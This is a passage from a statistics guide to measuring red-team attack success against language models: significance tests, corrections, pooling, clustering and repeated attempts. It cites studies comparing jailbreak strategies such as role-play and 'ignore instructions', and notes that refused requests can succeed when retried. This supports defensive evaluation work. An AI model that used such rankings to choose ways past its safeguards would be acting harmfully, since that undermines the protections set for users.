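The size of the bias depends on how much the strategies really differ. If one is far better than the rest, it will rank first with or without luck, and its observed rate needs little correction. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected rate did best when differences were large, and that corrections helped when the options were similar. The bias also shrinks as the sample grows. Maple and colleagues also published rates for the best of as many as 36 configurations, but each rate was based on 100 requests, so luck affected it less than it would with six.

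### Testing the whole table first

Before comparing any pair, one can ask whether the table as a whole shows more variation between strategies than luck would. Cochran's Q does this for success-or-failure results on shared objectives. With *s* strategies, *Tᵢ* successes for strategy *i*, *Lⱼ* successes on objective *j* and *S* successes in total,

Q = (*s* − 1) × ( *s* Σ*Tᵢ*² − *S*² ) / ( *s* × *S* − Σ*Lⱼ*² ).

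The numerator grows as the successes concentrate on a few strategies. The denominator allows for differences between objectives, and an objective on which every strategy fails adds nothing to it. In the invented table the squared strategy totals add up to 16 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 25, and the squared objective totals to 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 19, so

Q = 4 × (125 − 81) / (45 − 19) = 6.77.

If the strategies were equally good and there were many objectives, Q would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives *p* of about 0.15, but six objectives are too few to trust that approximation.

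A permutation test replaces it with counting. If the strategies don't differ, the labels A to E are interchangeable within each objective, so the three successes on objective 1 could have belonged to any three strategies. Shuffling the results within each objective gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 25,000 equally likely tables. Of these, 4,470 have a Q of 6.77 or more, so the exact *p*-value is 0.18. If there are too many tables to enumerate, a program can draw random shuffles, but Chandrahas notes that this limits the resolution of the *p*-value to roughly one divided by the number of shuffles.

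The mid-p test gave *p* = 0.0625 for A against E, but it assumes the pair was chosen in advance, and A and E were picked after the results were known. The same 25,000 tables can account for that selection. In 17% of them, the best and worst strategies are at least four successes apart.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends testing whether the models differ as a group before making claims about any pair. For binary scores he suggests Friedman's test, which gives the same statistic as Cochran's Q when corrected for ties. He applied this approach to six small language models that had answered the same 1,497 exam questions, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%, and found that they clearly differed as a group (*p* = 0.0005).

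The invented table fails this first test, so the ranking from A down to E could easily be luck, though the strategies may still differ in how well they work.

### Correcting for ten comparisons

Five strategies make ten pairs. If no strategies differed and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Tests of pairs that share a strategy aren't independent, so the chance is about 29% in large samples. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and found at least one false positive among the six pairs in 19% of 2,000 repetitions, compared with the 26% expected under independence. He attributes part of the gap to the correlation between the models' scores, but four models with uncorrelated scores would also give about 20%, because each model appears in three of the six pairs.

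Three common corrections deal with this, and they don't all promise the same thing.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, *m*. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of making any false claim, at or below 5%. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the correction lowered the rate of false positives from 19% to 4%.

Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni but loses less statistical power. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Every test that passes under Bonferroni also passes under Holm, and sometimes others do too. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated evaluation, one candidate rule failed under Bonferroni but passed under Holm because six other tests had already passed.

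The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the claims made. It compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, finds the largest *p*-value at or below its threshold, and accepts the claims for that *p*-value and all smaller ones. The original version assumed independent tests, but statisticians have extended it to some kinds of dependence.

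The next table applies all three to the seven smallest of ten *p*-values from a hypothetical run much larger than the one in this reference.

| *p*-value (invented data) | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
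| 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

All seven p-values are below 0.05. Two remain significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and six under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm suits a team that must not make a single wrong claim about a competitor's product. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a team listing attacks to investigate, which can tolerate one wrong entry in twenty.

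Real data can show the same pattern. Gelman, Hill and Yajima's *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) looked at a programme for premature babies at eight sites. The programme had a significant effect at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni. Bonferroni doesn't need the tests to be independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, although the paper describes it as implicitly assuming independence.

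In Mandujano Reyes's data, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant under a different but equally defensible statistical model, which gave *p* = 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

For the invented run, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005. With *d* discordant objectives, the *p*-value from McNemar's exact test can't be lower than 1/2^(*d*−1), so a pair of strategies needs at least nine, all favouring the same strategy, to get below the threshold (nine give *p* = 0.0039). A run with eight or fewer objectives therefore can't produce a significant pair, and this one has six. The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections don't help either, because the smallest of the ten *p*-values is 0.125.

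Correcting for multiple comparisons requires a larger sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a figure of about 2.1 times as many test items for a family of 40 pairs. By the same formula, ten pairs need 1.7 times as many, so distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 50% one with 80% power would take about 153 results per strategy instead of 90.

The correction also depends on which comparisons count as the family. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* defines two families before anyone sees a *p*-value, one for neighbours in the ranking and another for all pairs. With five strategies, the first contains four tests and the second contains ten. Testing only A against E and calling it a single test would be cheating, because that pair could only be picked after the run finished. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrects over all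 28 pairs of eight systems even where it prints only seven comparisons, so that the size of the family doesn't depend on which system wins.

### Pulling the estimates together

Gelman and colleagues object to this approach. They doubt that two treatments ever have exactly equal effects, so they care little about the chance of wrongly concluding that the effects differ. They worry more about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. Corrections widen the intervals or raise the threshold for significance but leave the estimates unchanged, so A's estimated success rate would still be 67%.

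Their alternative is partial pooling, which estimates each strategy's rate partly from its own results and partly from those of all strategies. With no pooling, A's estimate is 67% and E's is 0%. With complete pooling, both are 30%. Partial pooling gives estimates between these extremes. It treats the five underlying rates as draws from a common distribution, so a very high or very low score is assumed to be partly due to luck.

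For success rates, the common distribution is usually a Beta distribution. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) writes it in terms of a mean and a strength, here called μ and κ:

underlying rate ~ Beta( μκ, (1 − μ)κ ).

The strength works like a number of earlier results. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is

( *k* + μκ ) / ( *n* + κ ).

With a mean of 30% and a strength of ten, the prior has the same effect as adding three successes and seven failures to each strategy's results. A's estimate becomes (4 + 3)/(6 + 10), or 44%, and E's becomes 3/16, or 19%. A still leads, but by 25 percentage points instead of 67. A's 95% interval is 21% to 68%, and the probability that its underlying rate is higher than E's falls from 99% to 95%.

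The prior changes a strategy's estimated success rate less when the strategy has more results. If the testers had tried A on 24 objectives and succeeded on 16 (67%), the same prior would give an estimate of 56%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this kind on three question sets, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, to reduce the noise in the results from the smallest set.

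The weak point is the strength, which somebody has to choose or estimate.

| Strength of the prior | A | B and D | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 67% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 results | 58% | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 results | 44% | 31% | 25% | 19% |
| 50 results | 34% | 30% | 29% | 27% |
| Unlimited (complete pooling) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Widely scattered strategy rates suggest a weak prior and similar rates suggest a strong one, but five strategies provide little evidence either way. With the mean held at 30%, the five observed scores are 2.2 times as likely under a strength of ten as under a strength of two, and only 1.2 times as likely under a strength of ten as they would be if all the strategies had identical rates. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing between 58% and 34% for A. The 30% is also an estimate from the same thirty attempts, so an interval that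 treats it as known is somewhat too narrow.

Researchers do fit such models to five groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) analysed success on five laboratory tasks, both with separate estimates for each task and with partial pooling. It chose a pooled model because that model predicted held-out results better. This is a reasonable basis for the choice, but five tasks give little information about how much tasks vary in general.

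For a small red-team run, it is probably best to show the estimates at two or three strengths and see whether the decision changes. If A gets attention first at every strength, the exact figure doesn't matter much. If the decision depends on whether A succeeds more than half the time, the run can't support that decision.

### A model with strategy as a factor

A larger study can include strategy in a regression model alongside other factors that affect success. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested how language and the use of images affect attacks on four models. Experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios, each using one type of strategy. The researchers ran each scenario in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without an image, and 18 people gave the responses a total of 52,272 ratings.

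The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which predicts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes over failures) from fixed and random effects. The fixed effects included strategy, language, target model and type of harm, and the effect of strategy could differ between languages. The random effects gave each scenario and each rater its own adjustment, drawn from a common distribution. The model therefore partially pooled the estimates for scenarios and raters, but not those for strategies. The researchers used a weak prior on the strategy effects and say they did so to avoid strong shrinkage.

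Six named strategies and a leftover group called "other" make 21 pairs. Ford and colleagues judged each pair separately and called a difference credible if its 95% interval excluded zero. Eight pairs met that standard. If all the strategies were equally effective, about one pair would meet it by chance, so eight is well above what chance would produce. But six of the eight involve the same strategy, "ignore instructions", which did worse than every other group. The table therefore gives good evidence that this strategy is weak, but much less evidence about how the others rank.

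It also shows how a small group can rank first. "Other" has the highest estimate, at 3.5 times the reference strategy's odds of success, but it contains only seven scenarios and its interval runs from 0.9 to 13.3. Role-play, with 127 scenarios, comes second at 2.2 times the odds, with an interval of 1.0 to 4.0. Partial pooling across strategies would have pulled "other" towards the average much more than role-play. Ford and colleagues sensibly single out role-play in their text, rather than the higher-ranked "other".

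### The case for tolerating false alarms

All these precautions protect against claiming a difference that isn't there. A defender looking for weaknesses may have more reason to worry about missing a real one. The team wastes an afternoon retesting A if it is a false alarm, but if A is a real weakness and the team dismisses it as "not significant", attackers may find it first. With six objectives and a threshold of 0.005, applying a correction would rule out every lead the run could produce.

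Berman and colleagues' analysis supports the defender here. Regret depends only on which option someone chooses, not on the estimate attached to it, and choosing the option with the highest observed rate kept regret low in their simulations. Partial pooling doesn't change the choice either when every strategy has the same number of attempts, because it moves the estimates closer together without changing their order. So the raw ranking is a good guide to what to retest first, but a report shouldn't give 67% as A's success rate.

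The argument works for picking leads but not for dropping strategies. Even if every strategy succeeded 30% of the time, at least one in the table would score 0/6, as E did, in 47% of runs, so a team that drops its last-placed strategy may lose a good one.

The top-scoring strategy may also not be the best one. Suppose one strategy has a true success rate of 50% and the other four have 30%. With six results each, the best strategy finishes first or ties for first in 64% of runs, and finishes in the top two, counting ties, in 84%. Retesting the top two or three is therefore safer than retesting only the first.

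### Confirming on fresh objectives

A two-stage design lets a team follow its leads freely and still end up with a rate it can report:

1. Try all the strategies on a first set of objectives, having decided beforehand how many will go forward.
2. Take the leaders, including any that tie, and stop refining them.
3. Try each of them once on new objectives from the same source, with the number fixed in advance.
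4. Report the rates from the second stage alone.

The retest has to use new objectives because A's success may partly reflect luck in which six were chosen. If so, a retest on the same six would repeat that luck, and the team might mistake the result for confirmation.

Suppose A then succeeds on 12 of 30 fresh objectives. Its rate is 40%, with an ordinary Wilson interval of 25% to 58%. No correction is necessary because the second-stage results weren't used to choose A. Adding the first six results would raise the rate to 16/36, or 44%, and reintroduce some selection bias. If the team also chooses one strategy to compare with A before the second stage, it makes one comparison instead of ten. The threshold is then 0.05, and six discordant objectives are enough if they all favor the same strategy, whereas the corrected test needed nine.

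The first stage can also guide how many fresh attempts each strategy gets. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* allocates attempts in proportion to the square root of each task's expected variance, with at least one per task. With the prior worth ten results, E would get about four fifths as many attempts as A, despite its 0/6 result. This rule is designed to make the overall average precise, so a team that wants to learn about its leading strategies should give those more attempts.

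When fresh objectives aren't available, the analyst can use cross-fitting, which means picking the leader on one half of the data, estimating its rate on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. Berman and colleagues found that it removed bias best when the options were similar. Six objectives are too few for it. In the invented table, A leads on objectives 1 to 3 and scores 1/3 on objectives 4 to 6. A and C tie on objectives 4 to 6, and they score 3/3 and 0/3 on objectives 1 to 3. The final estimate is 67% if the analyst breaks the tie in favor of A, and 17% if in favor of C.

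### Heatmaps with many small cells

Dashboards make it easy to pick out the best and worst strategies because they show every combination at once and draw the eye to the extremes. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one from the security company Dreadnode. Its most detailed view is a grid of attack types and transformations, which are ways of rewriting a request. Each cell shows the success rate for one combination and is coloured by severity. According to the paper, a fully red row means the model cannot defend against that transformation, whatever the attack type, and a fully red column means the attack succeeds whatever the transformation.

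Whether a run can fairly identify the best and worst strategies depends on how many results it has for each one. In the paper's case study, an AI agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, using three attack types and five transformations (counting "none" as one). Spread evenly, that is about 45 attacks for each of the 15 combinations, which is enough to notice large differences. Suppose instead that each combination had six attacks and a true success rate of 30%. At least one combination would then succeed four or more times in 67% of runs, and at least one would fail all six times in 85% of runs.

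A whole row can also show 100% by luck. The case study reports an overall success rate of 85%. If that were the underlying rate in every cell and each cell had six results, there would be a 24% chance that at least one of the five rows showed 100% in all three of its cells.

The tool offers more than 45 attack types and 450 transformations, or over 20,000 possible cells, so a user could test a very large grid with only a few attempts per cell. Operators can also tell the agent to focus on areas where earlier attacks partly succeeded. This is a good way to find failures, but it means that which cells get more attempts depends on early luck.

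A dashboard can reduce the problem by printing the count in each cell and colouring by the lower end of the interval instead of the observed rate. A cell with 6/6 would then get the colour for 61%, and one with 45/45 the colour for 92%. Partial pooling also works better on a large grid than on five strategies, because many cells give a much better estimate of how much the underlying rates vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations early, pools its cells this way and uses the shrinkage to settle cells whose own results were inconclusive. Such a verdict rests partly on results from other cells, so a team should still test the combination on fresh objectives before acting on a single red cell.

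## Repeated tests of the same objectives

Testers can get more than six results for strategy A by running it again on the same objectives. Suppose they try A ten times on each objective and it succeeds 10, 10, 9, 6, 4 and 1 times (invented data), for a total of 40 successes in 60 attempts. The rate is still 67%, but the Wilson interval narrows from 30% to 90% for 4/6 to 54% to 77% for 40/60.

That interval is far too narrow for A's success rate on objectives of this sort, because the sixty results aren't independent. After nine successes on objective 1, the testers learn little from a tenth, and they learn nothing from it about a seventh objective. If A's result on each objective never varied, the nine extra rounds would repeat the first, and the testers would know no more than they did after six attempts.

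### What sixty results are worth

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how closely results on the same objective resemble one another. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between objectives:

ρ = σ_b² / ( σ_b² + σ_w² ).

Here σ_b² is the variance of the underlying success rates across objectives, and σ_w² is the average variance of repeated results on one objective. ρ is 0 if all objectives are equally easy, and 1 if each objective always gives the same result but results differ between objectives.

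The cost of this resemblance follows from adding up variances. Suppose each result has variance σ² and each pair of results on the same objective has covariance ρσ². The sum of *m* results on one objective then has *m* variance terms and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × ( 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ ).

Independent results would give *m*σ². The extra factor is the design effect:

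design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If the objectives are independent, the same factor applies to the variance of the whole rate. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. For A's sixty results, ρ is 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the results are about as informative as 11 independent ones.

| Design | Attempts | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.75 |
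|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 objectives, 1 attempt each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 objectives, 10 attempts each | 60 | 16.2 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 6 objectives, 20 attempts each | 120 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| 12 objectives, 10 attempts each | 120 | 32.4 | 21.8 | 15.5 |
| 60 objectives, 1 attempt each | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 objectives, unlimited attempts | – | 20 | 12 | 8 |

At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the repeats raises the effective sample size from 10.9 to 11.4, while doubling the objectives raises it to 21.8. More repeats of the same six objectives can't raise it above 6/ρ, which is 12 here. With an effective sample size of 10.9, the Wilson interval for A is 38% to 87%.

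### Estimating the correlation

To estimate ρ, an analyst compares the scatter between objectives with the scatter within them. If *MS*_b is *m* times the variance of the objectives' observed rates, and *MS*_w is the average variance of the results within an objective, then

ρ ≈ ( *MS*_b − *MS*_w ) / ( *MS*_b + (*m* − 1) × *MS*_w ).

For A, *MS*_b is 1.347 and *MS*_w is 0.122, which gives a correlation of 0.50. The subtraction is necessary because observed rates differ by chance even when the underlying rates are equal. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) makes this correction and uses only configurations with at least three completed runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler estimate that uses the variance of the observed rates without the correction. The omission makes little difference with the 64 trials per question that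 they mostly used. With two attempts per objective, the simpler estimate would give a correlation of about 0.33 even if every objective were equally easy.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents on two sets of research and reasoning questions. These were tests of ability, not attacks, so 0.5 is plausible for a red-team run but not established. They describe a correlation of 0.75 or more as "good reliability" because the agent behaves consistently on each question. But when the correlation is that high, repeating the same questions adds very little to an estimate of the average rate.

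Six objectives also give a poor estimate of ρ. For A's results, the standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the sixty results could be equivalent to anywhere from about 7 to 20 independent ones. That interval is only a rough guide, because it assumes normally distributed data, which successes and failures aren't. Pooling results from several strategies can make the estimate worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* warns that pooling raw scores across tasks makes differences between task averages look like differences between the units under study, which inflates the correlation. Pooling A's results with E's would inflate it in the same way if each combination of strategy and objective counted as a unit.

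### When repeats are worth buying

With *n* objectives and *m* attempts on each, the variance of the overall rate has two parts:

variance of the rate = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*n* × *m*).

Adding objectives shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding repeats shrinks only the second. For A's sixty results, σ_b² and σ_w² are both about 0.122, so the standard error is √(0.122/6 + 0.122/60), or 15.0 percentage points. Doubling the repeats would lower it to 14.6 points, and doubling the objectives to 10.6.

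If the question is only about these six objectives, the first part does not apply and the standard error is 4.5 points. Treating the sixty results as independent gives 6.1 points, which is too high for these six objectives and much too low for the wider population. NIST shows the overestimate in real data, where the usual formula gave unnecessarily wide intervals for models' accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

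Miller considers questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the correlation between repeats 1/3. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, four times by a half, and six times by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

For a fixed number of attempts, the second part of the variance is the same however the testers divide them, so the best design uses as many objectives as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 questions asked four times each with 10 questions asked 40 times each. The first design's standard error is 68% lower. Their example assumes that the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, a correlation of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured. But a more realistic correlation of 0.30 still gives a reduction of 61%. Oddly, they also recommend a standard error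 formula that divides by the total number of trials, as if all the trials were independent, which Miller specifically warns against.

Two tasks with the same average success rate can need different numbers of repeats. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mixed-effects model can separate the variance between repeated attempts at the same question from the variance between questions. In an example from NIST's summary of the work, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, the models were more consistent when repeating the same table question, but their performance varied more between table questions. Repeats would therefore help more with the fallacy task, and new questions would help more with the table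 task.

Repeats are most useful for measuring how reliably attacks succeed on one objective. *The Great Pretender* points out that a single attempt can't show whether a success is consistent, and proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if every one of several evaluations finds a harmful response. This standard is demanding, since a prompt that succeeds 80% of the time would pass all ten of ten independent evaluations only 11% of the time. The plain rate for each objective is usually more informative. For objective 4, A's 6/10 gives a Wilson interval of 31% to 83%, and for objective 1, 10/10 gives 72% to 100%. Ordinary binomial methods apply here if the attempts are separate and the attacker doesn't learn from one to the next.

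The same applies to checking a fix. If A succeeded in all ten attempts on objective 1 before the fix and in none of ten afterwards, that is very strong evidence that the fix works against A on objective 1, but weak evidence about other objectives, especially if the developers used objective 1 to design the fix. A request that is refused the first time may also succeed when repeated, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they sent each request 100 times unchanged.

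Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make the results less noisy. In his example of a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature to zero removes all variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt is 1/4 either way, so the tester gains no precision and can no longer improve it by repeating questions. The test also no longer measures the system at the temperature people use.

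### The overall rate in the invented run

If all thirty attempts in the original table were independent, the standard error of the 30% overall rate would be √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 percentage points.

Taking one average per objective allows for clustering. These averages are 60%, 40%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 0%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Dividing that by √6 gives a standard error of 8.6 points, almost the same as before.

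Clustering barely changes the standard error because two effects nearly cancel. Some objectives seem easier than others (three strategies succeeded on objective 1 and none on objective 6), which makes results on the same objective more alike. But the testers tried the same five strategies on every objective, so no objective has a high rate merely because it got more of the strong ones. If each strategy worked equally well on all objectives, this balance would reduce the standard error to 7.3 points. The differences between objectives bring it back up to 8.6.

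The small number of objectives still matters, because the estimate of 8.6 points comes from only six averages. In another run the averages might be closer together or further apart. The *t* distribution allows for this by replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, which is 2.57 for six averages. The interval is therefore 30% plus or minus 22 points, or about 8% to 52%, compared with the Wilson interval of 17% to 48% for thirty independent attempts. Testing twelve objectives would reduce the multiplier to 2.20, but running the whole table ten times would leave it at 2.57 because there would still be only six averages.

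For strategy A's sixty results, the *t* method gives an interval of 28% to 105%. A success rate can't exceed 100%, which is a reason to prefer the adjusted Wilson interval of 38% to 87%. However, the Wilson calculation treats the correlation as known, so its interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

Miller introduced language model evaluators to clustered standard errors, a social science method that does the same job when groups have different sizes. For *N* results with average *s̄*, his formula is

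SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results on the same objective. If paired results tend to fall on the same side of the average, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. MGSM's 2,500 questions form 250 groups of ten, so the design effect formula implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

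In the invented table, the formula gives 8.0 points, less than the 8.6 from the objective averages, because it doesn't correct for having only six groups. The groups in a sample are closer overall to their own average than to the population's, so the formula tends to underestimate the error. With hundreds of groups, the difference would be negligible. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, fail in small samples.

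Clustering reduces precision much more when a few objectives supply all the successes, as one of the 14 scenarios did in Anthropic's computer-use test. If the 2,800 attempts were independent, the standard error of the 0.54% success rate would be 0.14 points. Calculated from the 14 scenarios' success rates instead, it is 0.54 points, as large as the rate itself and about what 185 independent attempts would give. The test gives a good idea of how often the attacker succeeded in that one scenario, but not of how often it would find another scenario like it.

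### Are published standard errors half what they should be?

Standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). If this finding applied here, the correct standard error would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published one.

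Kaplan's summary is broader than the evidence supports. The May 2026 version of Messing's paper gives the range for its own demonstrations, not for a survey of typical evaluations. The missing uncertainty also comes mostly from choices such as prompt wording and which AI model judges the answers, not from repeating the same questions. It would be a mistake to double a red-team standard error on this basis and assume that this accounts for clustering.

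Messing notes that several benchmarks publish intervals that count only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, such intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When he allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between the programs that connect models to the tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He advises treating the published intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

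He also tested how to use a fixed budget on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Asking every question three times used two thirds of the budget on repeats that added almost nothing. The better approach was to add questions until all 200 available were in use, then vary the wording of the prompt.

### Planning by the number of sources

Different objectives may also resemble one another if they come from the same source. Six phishing requests that a tester adapted from one example are closer to repeats than to six separate objectives. The design effect applies to them too, with each source treated as a group.

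In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision a team loses by using fewer sources. His predictions used the design effect, which he credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. He compared them with real evaluation results that he had not used to make them.

Qiu's first test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different details. A small open model answered every problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty and measured how much the model's score varied between sets.

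| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

All four designs have 100 problems, and their ordinary intervals are about equally wide. But with ten templates, the score varied three and a half times as much as with 100 templates, and the 95% interval contained the true score about half the time.

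To predict this increase, Qiu estimated the correlation from problems based on 15 of the original questions and checked the prediction on problems based on the other 85. With the estimated correlation of 0.74, the simple formula predicts that the standard deviation for ten templates with ten variants each will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. The measured factor was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the hundred-template design used a large share of the available templates, which made its score unusually stable. A formula that allows for this predicted 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions for the designs were mostly between 13% too low and 16% too high.

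The second test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, with public results for 129 systems. Tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated (about 0.04). Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation by a factor of 1.25, so those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Results from ten earlier systems predicted a factor of 1.27, and results from three predicted it nearly as well.

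A red team that has kept the result of each attempt can use its old runs as the pilot and estimate the correlation for its own sources without making new attempts. Running a new pilot is less appealing because Qiu recommends at least 15 sources, more than many small runs contain in total. His mathematics pilot also took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems.

Outside data matter most when a run has very few sources. Resampling whole templates from an evaluated set of ten produced intervals that covered the right score 85% of the time. The equivalent method never covered it when there was only one repository, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from one. Widening the ordinary intervals with the pilot correlation brought coverage to 93–98% on the more concentrated designs in both tests.

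Neither test shows that a correlation measured on one system applies to others. The correlation varied considerably among the SWE-bench systems, and Qiu describes his prediction as suitable for a typical system. The correlation may vary even more among attack strategies, and one measured before a new defence was added could be badly out of date.

### Which population the objectives represent

All these standard errors describe how the rate might change if the testers drew other objectives in the same way. Miller explicitly treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population". When someone writes red-team objectives by hand, it is often unclear what that population would be.

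If the testers chose the six objectives because an earlier version of the system had failed on them, even six thousand attempts would give a precise rate only for objectives with a history of failure. Six objectives about phishing can't support a claim about weapons or self-harm. Messing's example is a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech, which can give a precise estimate of only part of what it should measure. Survey researchers call this coverage error, and clustered standard errors don't include it.

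How testers choose among sources can also shift the average. When Qiu gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, regardless of how many tasks it held, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. A red team that picks harm categories with equal probability and then reports a plain average could have the same problem if real requests are concentrated in a few categories.

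Near-duplicates also limit the inference, because a list that contains them tests fewer distinct objectives than its length suggests. Nguyen and colleagues used a selection of 50 requests from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question, but treated the question as the independent unit and resampled whole questions when calculating uncertainty. Two of his tests each have 30 questions and 180 paraphrases. If results for paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 paraphrases would be equivalent to about 51 independent questions. If six wordings of one harmful request were as closely related as variants of a mathematics template, they would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent objectives.

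A team can avoid much of this by listing more candidate objectives than it needs, merging those that are essentially the same, fixing the number from each category, and drawing at random within categories. Fixing the numbers also has a statistical benefit. In a third data set, Qiu found that ordinary intervals contained the right score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between draws, and 99% of the time when he held the mix constant.

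When objectives are drawn at random from a short list, the team can also report a smaller standard error, because it has tested much of the list. Suppose a provider prohibits ten specific behaviours, with one objective for each, and the testers draw six at random. They have tested six tenths of the population, so only four tenths of the first part of the variance remains. For A's sixty results, the standard error falls from 15 points to about 10. If the team tests all ten behaviours, the first part disappears, and only more repeats can make the rate more precise.

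## Success within several attempts

Repeating the same objectives adds little precision, but attackers can also retry, and they need only one success. Many published rates therefore measure success within *k* attempts, the share of objectives on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing *k*. A rate of 80% could come from an attack that succeeds 80% of the time and gets one attempt, or from one that succeeds 1% of the time and gets 160.

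### From one attempt to ten

Suppose every attempt on an objective has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so

Pr(success within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At 10% per attempt, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of success.

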